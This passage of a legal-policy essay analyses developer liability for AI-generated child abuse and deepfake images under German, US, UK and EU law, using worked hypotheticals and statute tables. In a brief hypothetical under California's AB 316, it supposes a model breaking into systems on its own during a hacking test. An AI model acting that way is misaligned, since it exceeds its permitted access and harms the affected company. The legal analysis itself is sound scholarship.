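Marketing can provide further evidence. If a model's stated purpose is to make CSAM, there is little doubt about intent, and even a stated purpose of producing nudity can help a prosecutor. On this analysis, "Spicy Mode" would count against xAI, though sexual images of consenting adults are a lawful product, and advertising them does not prove that a developer accepted that its model would make sexual images of children.

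If a third party modifies the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever changed it last, because the original developer is further removed from the user.

The analysis by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues is least convincing on terms of use. They argue that a clause forbidding CSAM can show that the provider foresaw "and accepted" the risk. The clause does show foresight, but people do not normally forbid what they accept, and treating the clause as proof of acceptance would punish the provider for taking a precaution. The clause is evidence of acceptance only if the provider never enforced it.

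Continued supply after notice is much better evidence. A provider that stores users' images is not liable for illegal ones until it has actual knowledge of them, and then must remove or block them without delay. If it knows that users are sharing CSAM through its service and lets them continue, it may be aiding distribution. If it knowingly sells data that contains such images, it may be distributing them itself. Grok posted its altered pictures publicly on X, so making an image and publishing it were often a single step. That brings its operator closer to the distribution offence than the operator of an app that shows each picture only to the person who requested it.

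### The protection for ordinary business

On its own, this analysis could make many people who sell useful things criminally liable. The owner of a hardware shop knows that a few of its crowbars will be used in burglaries, and accepts this in the sense that the shop stays open. German courts have therefore restricted liability for neutral, everyday business conduct. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues do not discuss this doctrine, but their idea of a tolerable risk serves a similar purpose.

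The Federal Court of Justice set out the limits in 2000, in a case about a bank employee who helped customers move money abroad anonymously to evade tax. If the customer's conduct is aimed only at committing a crime and the helper knows this, the help loses its everyday character and is punishable. If the helper merely thinks the customer might commit a crime, the help is normally lawful, unless the risk is so high that the helper has in effect chosen to support someone recognisably inclined to commit the crime.

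This protects most operators of general models from liability for users they know nothing about. It may even protect people who seek out dubious customers. CyberBunker, a data centre in a former military bunker, hosted illegal online markets. In 2021 a court in Trier convicted its operators of belonging to a criminal organisation. But it did not convict them of aiding the roughly 249,000 crimes that customers had allegedly committed through their servers, because prosecutors had not proved that the operators knew enough about those crimes.

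Prosecutors have tried before to extend criminal liability to those who provide a new technology. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of the internet provider CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because users had reached CSAM through the service. A higher court overturned the conviction the next year. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI, but the French prosecutor's request concerning xAI has since changed the situation.

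### One director, several laws

Suppose a small company runs a general image-editing service. Its filter has blocked one account 40 times for trying to make sexual images from photographs of schoolchildren. An engineer tells the managing director that the filter misses about one such request in 20 and a better filter is available. If the user tries 40 more times, the chance that at least one request succeeds is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 per cent.

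The director is disgusted and hopes the filter will work. But the company is short of money, so he keeps the old filter and leaves the account open to collect its subscription fee. The following week, the service makes an illegal image for that user.

| Rule | What must be shown | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| German aiding | The director saw the offence as possible and accepted it | Director probably liable |
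| French complicity | The director knowingly helped the offence | Uncertain, because he thought the offence likely but not certain |
| US federal aiding and abetting | The director wanted the offence to succeed | Director not liable without more evidence |
| US negligence | A careful company would have acted differently | Company probably liable to the child, if it owed a duty of care |
| UK Online Safety Act | The company's measures were not proportionate | Company probably liable to a fine, if users can share images on the service |

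A German court could reason that the director saw the danger as clearly as the robbers saw the danger of the strap, and that he resigned himself to it for the money. The protection for ordinary business probably would not apply, because this customer was recognisably trying to commit a crime.

An American prosecutor would have to prove purpose, and the director gained nothing from the image itself. He would have preferred that the filter catch the request and the customer keep paying. Even a court that inferred intent from near-certainty might hesitate to do so at 87 per cent. But if he later learned that the image was on the company's server and kept it, he could be guilty of knowing possession in the United States.

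The German result depends heavily on the blocked account. If the director had known only that the filter missed one in 20 such requests across all users, a German court would have to decide whether selling an imperfect but useful product was still ordinary business. A defence lawyer would have a good chance of persuading the court that it was.

### Hosted services and published weights

A developer that publishes its weights never sees an account like that one. This makes Germany's protection for neutral conduct more useful to the developer, and makes purpose even harder to prove in the United States. Plaintiffs in the United States are suing over both kinds of product. A class action over sexual images of children names Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion weights are public, and xAI (Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026)).

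Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise providers to host their models so that they can respond quickly to misuse. They acknowledge that a provider that hosts its model also learns of misuse, but think an expert provider will often know of it anyway. Their advice is sound for a provider that intends to act on what it sees, but one that intends to ignore abuse reports would be safer from conviction if it published the weights, because it would then not see how people used the model.

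The German analysis partly corrects this by requiring safeguards to be current at each download, not only on the day of publication. A developer that leaves an old model on its download page for three years supplies it again to each new user. It can't retrieve earlier copies, but it can replace the file or take down the page. This rule is hard to apply to image models, because users can often remove safeguards in the weights. Removing nudity or pictures of children from the training data is a more lasting safeguard than a filter that users can switch off, though further training can undo it too.

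The hardest case is a developer that publishes version 2 of a model after researchers have documented that people used version 1 to make CSAM. A prosecutor would say that the developer can no longer claim to have trusted that nobody would do this, and that it released the new version anyway, for prestige or market share, giving up any chance of stopping the next user. If the model is popular, some illegal use is practically certain, and German law treats a result as intended if the person foresaw it as certain, even if they deplore it.

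There are good reasons not to draw that inference from the release alone. The developer may have cleaned the training data and tested whether the old methods still worked, which would be evidence that it trusted its precautions. If the earlier misuse depended on a stranger's fine-tuning, the stranger is the more obvious accomplice. Version 1 also remains available, so the new release may add little to what offenders can already do, although that does not excuse a developer whose model an offender actually used. If documented misuse were enough, hardly anyone could publish a capable image model in Germany, not even a university that wanted others to check its research. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that current law may unintentionally criminalise such sharing.

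The release should therefore prove that the developer foresaw the illegal use, but whether the developer accepted it should depend on what it did between the two versions. A developer that trained version 2 on the same data, skipped the tests that had exposed version 1 and rejected a cheap fix has little basis for claiming it trusted that things would go well. Even then, a German prosecutor would have to overcome the protection for neutral conduct, which is difficult when the developer knows nothing about the user. An American prosecutor would lack proof of purpose unless the developer had promoted the illegal use.

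## Statutes that set their own knowledge standard

Legislatures can define what an AI company must have known or intended to be liable, rather than leaving the question to judges. Since 2024, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written several such tests. Under some, a particular kind of notice counts as knowledge. Under others, liability depends on what someone built a tool for, what a careful developer would have foreseen, or whether the developer met a reporting deadline.

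### Notices and deadlines

California's AB 621 lets people sue over realistic fake sexual images of themselves. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code*. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) defines a "deepfake pornography service" as one whose "primary purpose" is to create such images. Courts must presume that the operator of such a service knew the people in the images had not consented, unless the operator produces their written consent. It is no defence that the operator told users not to make such images.

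A general-purpose model has uses besides making these images, so its developer is more likely to face a claim as a supplier. AB 621 covers anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" their creation and sharing. This standard is much broader than the federal criminal rule, under which a helper must want the crime to succeed.

Suppose a developer sells access to its model to an app for undressing people in photographs. A person shown in one of the pictures, or a public prosecutor, can send the developer evidence of what the app does and how the developer's service keeps it running. If the developer has not taken "all necessary steps" within 30 days to stop serving the app, a court must presume that the developer broke the law unless it shows otherwise.

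According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers included suppliers in AB 621 because many deepfake sites operate anonymously or offshore. The analysis compares hosting companies and payment processors to hotels, which are liable in California for knowingly allowing human trafficking on their premises. The comparison is incomplete because AB 621 also covers suppliers that are only reckless.

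A victim can recover statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A prosecutor can seek $25,000 for each violation without proving harm. To comply, a developer needs a monitored address for complaints, a record of which businesses use its model, and a quick way to end their access.

A warning from a researcher or a charity does not start the 30 days, although it could help prove actual knowledge. The law also exempts conduct protected by section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from most claims over what other people post. A company that merely hosts a deepfake site might rely on that exemption, but a developer whose own model generated the pictures has a weaker claim to it. If the app runs on downloaded weights, the developer may have no service to stop.

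The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621* records that TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the bill. One risk is that a supplier will drop a lawful customer, such as a figure-drawing app, because that is cheaper than disputing whether the evidence in a notice was "sufficient".

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms much less time, requiring them to remove an intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of (Federal Trade Commission, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). The Commission began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. The request must identify the image and include a signature, contact details and a good-faith statement that the person shown did not consent to publication (Free Speech Coalition, *Reminder*). The Act's criminal offence, by contrast, covers only "knowingly publishing"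 such images (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026).

The removal duty mainly affects services that primarily provide a forum for user posts, as National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who requested it. The duty also applies to existing pictures, so a platform can comply even if its model later makes a new one.

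Law firms differ on how strict the removal duty is. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* advises that one complaint is enough to establish a breach if it shows that a valid request was made and the image is still online. ZwillGen quotes the statutory test as a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform with a good system could argue that missing one request is not a breach.

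To obtain fines of up to $53,088 per violation under the FTC Act, the FTC must also show that the company knew its conduct was prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has made this easier to prove by writing to platforms about their responsibilities, as *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* reports.

Platforms have little reason to refuse a doubtful request. If a reviewer thinks a request has only a 1 per cent chance of being valid, refusing it carries an expected fine of up to about $531. Removing the picture costs almost nothing, and ZwillGen notes that the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material by mistake. Feiner warns in *America’s dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* that the Act could help government censors more than victims. For example, a politician could falsely describe an embarrassing but genuine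 news photograph as an intimate image.

### Tools for making abuse images

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. The thing can be a program, data or a service, and the maximum sentence is five years. In late August 2026, the official text of the Act still marked the section as not in force.

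The offence depends on the use for which someone made or adapted the tool, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the defendant knew of a particular image, or even that the tool had produced one. An ordinary image generator should fall outside the offence, because its developers built it to draw almost anything. But someone who fine-tunes that generator to make abuse images adapts it for that use. The case is harder when a developer trains a model to make pornography of adults and knows that it will also draw children. The developer could say that this was never the model's purpose, but a jury might not believe it if the developer had rejected an easy way to prevent such images.

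People who possess or supply one of these tools have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. This defence is easy to lose because it fails if they merely had grounds for suspicion, which would not be enough to make them liable for secondary copyright infringement in English law.

A website that stores models uploaded by its users faces less legal risk than a company that chooses which models to offer. The website commits no offence if it did not know what a file was and removed it promptly after finding out, so it can wait to act until it knows. The company, with more risk, should check its models' descriptions and sample pictures. The offence could discourage researchers from keeping such models to build detection tools, since they would have to prove that they were preventing, detecting or investigating crime.

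Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools for making fake intimate images and has been in force since 29 June 2026. It expressly replaces the maker's intention with an objective test. A tool counts as made or supplied for this use if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the person shown. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, in October 2026.

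This is a greater risk for developers of general models than section 72. A reasonable person might see an image service as an illegal tool if it undresses strangers on request and advertises its lack of restrictions, though a photo editor does not become one just because a skilled user can misuse it. The developer can protect itself by blocking such requests, testing the block and repairing it when users get round it. But the word "all" makes the defence demanding, because after an incident a prosecutor can usually identify another step the developer could have taken. Developers that publish weights will find the defence especially difficult because users can remove many safeguards.

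### Foreseeable misuse and autonomous systems

The European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must consider such misuse when they assess risks. Failing to think of an obvious misuse does not excuse a developer from this duty.

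Foreseeability also affects developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. A model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

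These duties have applied to newly released models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the breach was intentional or negligent. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can comply by listing plausible misuses, testing for them and recording why it accepted any that remained. Because almost anything looks foreseeable after it has happened, lawyers may prefer a long list of remote dangers to a serious investigation of the few that matter most.

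California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, instead bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a company harmed by a hacking test sued the developer in California, the developer could not defend itself by saying that its model had broken in on its own.

The claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case, including negligence if that was the claim. AB 316 lets the developer present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so it could argue that no careful company would have expected the model to escape. Keeping test records would help it support this argument. If courts confuse unforeseeable behaviour with autonomous behaviour, they might wrongly exclude that evidence, which would bring the law closer to strict liability.

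### Safety reports and Illinois's stalled shield

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks. The California law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the Illinois law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and does not let victims sue.

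A state can enforce these duties without proving that anyone at the company wanted or foresaw a disaster. It can show that the company published no safety framework, broke the one it published, or missed the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident (15 days in California, 72 hours in New York). The developer's beliefs matter more when California accuses it of making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, because SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

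Like OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, these documents can help plaintiffs in other cases prove that a company foresaw a danger. The laws may therefore encourage developers to write them defensively. If a developer stops testing after eleven weeks, it has broken a promise to test for twelve, but it is much harder to show that it broke a promise of "appropriate" testing. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, so a company can learn of fewer incidents by not looking hard for them. Illinois's audits should help with this familiar weakness.

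In February 2026, an Illinois senator introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. A developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" if it had published similar documents (a safety protocol and a transparency report) and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through either a weapon of mass destruction or certain autonomous conduct by the model.

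If the developer had met the conditions, victims of such a disaster could not have won by proving only that it was negligent. The bill would also have let the developer write its own protocol, with no minimum standard for the tests, and required it to follow that protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. A company that stopped monitoring for misuse a week after launch could arguably have kept its protection unless it was reckless.

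The full Senate never voted on the bill. Senators sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, the governor signed SB 315, which has no such shield.

### When the company itself commits a crime

Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes a British company guilty of an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Prosecutors must still prove the whole offence against that manager, including any mental state it requires. They cannot combine one employee's knowledge with another's, which the American court did in *Bank of New England*. A company might try to protect itself by keeping senior managers uninformed, so a sensible compliance policy would require staff to send them serious abuse reports.

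Florida is already suing OpenAI, and on 8 September 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed new penalties for chatbot companies that aid or abet crimes. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that they would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The penalties would include large fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the company's activity in the state.

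Practical control identifies who would be responsible but doesn't specify what they must have known. If lawmakers combine it with the intent usually required for aiding and abetting, prosecutors will face the same difficulty as in the Florida State University investigation, though with stronger penalties. If they drop the intent requirement, a company could be criminally liable for a crime committed by one of its millions of users, regardless of what its staff knew. Developers might then make their models refuse harmless questions about guns or medicines, or give up control by publishing the models' weights.

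### Forty days

Suppose a developer runs a general image model and a public gallery where users post the results. The developer also sells access to the model to an app devoted to undressing people in photographs. On 1 March, a 19-year-old student emails the developer with proof that the app has made sexual images of her and her 15-year-old sister. One of the pictures of her is in the gallery, and she asks the developer to remove it. An employee reads the email that day and believes it. On 10 April, 40 days later, the developer removes the picture, cuts off the app and repairs its filter.

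| Law or proposal | What matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AB 621 | Whether the developer stopped serving the app within 30 days | A court presumes that it unlawfully helped the app |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Whether it removed the picture within 48 hours | 38 days late, if the Act covers the gallery |
| UK section 72, once in force | Whether someone made or adapted the tool for child abuse images | Developer probably not guilty; the app's maker might be |
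| UK section 99 | Whether a reasonable person would think the developer supplied a tool for fake intimate images | Arguable, because it knowingly kept serving the app; the delay weakens its defence |
| EU AI Act | Whether the model has systemic risk and the developer handled that risk and any serious incident properly | Possible fine if it was at least negligent |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Whether this was a critical safety incident | Probably no incident report due |
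| AB 316 | Whether the developer blames the model's autonomy | It cannot use that defence |
| SB 3444, not enacted | Whether the harm was large enough for the shield | No protection |
| Florida's proposal | Practical control, plus any mental state in the final bill | Uncertain |

The developer probably knew enough for some older laws to apply as well. If the developer kept the sister's picture after learning what it showed, it risked a charge of knowing possession, and it may have had to report the case to the national clearinghouse well before day 40.

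The FTC Act allows a court to count each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation, so the penalty for a 38-day delay could reach about $2 million for one picture at the maximum rate. But California's presumption would not apply if a charity had sent the same proof about the app.

The developer might have a good explanation for part of the delay. Removing one picture takes minutes, but a hurried change to the filter could block medical images or leave the real problem in place. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a British amendment that separated reporting a problem from fixing it. An online service that identified a risk of making child abuse images would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom and 14 days to agree steps to reduce it. This developer's silence would have breached the reporting rule, but the developer would not have had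 to finish the repair within two days. Parliament did not include the amendment in section 72.

### Fixed duties or intent

Supporters of fixed duties want rules that an agency can enforce without reading years of internal email. To show that a platform ignored a request for 40 days, the FTC needs little more than the request and proof that the picture stayed online. Victims also benefit because they don't have to wait for a trial about what a manager believed, which may take years, while a picture can spread through a school in an afternoon. If the duty begins when the complaint arrives, a company gains nothing by avoiding learning about abuse.

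Supporters of keeping intent as the threshold reply that a missed deadline may show only that a start-up had a small staff and a poor spam filter. They also object to making developers responsible for everything a model can produce, because no developer can guarantee its output. The House of Lords provided an example in March 2026, when it approved amendments creating offences for unsafe chatbots. As moved, one would have punished anyone who created or supplied a chatbot that "encourages activity which threatens public safety", according to the record on Parallel Parliament. Another would have covered supplying a chatbot without assessing such risks. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) gives the possible sentence as five years.

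The duty to assess risks is reasonable because a developer can choose to perform it. The other offence went too far. A prison sentence should depend on more than a model answering one dangerous request, since even a model that has refused a million such requests may still answer one.

The British government opposed the amendments without defending an intent requirement. In a Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister said the government wanted to extend the Online Safety Act's duties to chatbots through regulations, partly to remove any doubt about services like Grok. The Act as passed gives ministers that power, and they must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament. This approach allows for consultation and different rules for different services, but victims have to wait for the regulations.

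OpenAI supported SB 3444, which critics consider unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill's liability shield would mainly have helped companies that were careless without being reckless, in the cases with the most victims. Developers that took sensible precautions already have a defence under ordinary law because they were not negligent. This weakens the best argument for the shield, which is that one terrorist's misuse could bankrupt such a developer.

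Fixed duties enforced by fines work best for small, checkable tasks, such as removing a particular picture or answering a complaint. Crimes punishable by prison should still require proof of a guilty mind, or at least allow a defence for someone who took reasonable precautions. Takedown deadlines also need some protection against abuse. Copyright law lets people recover damages from anyone who knowingly sends a false takedown notice, but neither AB 621 nor the TAKE IT DOWN Act has an equivalent.
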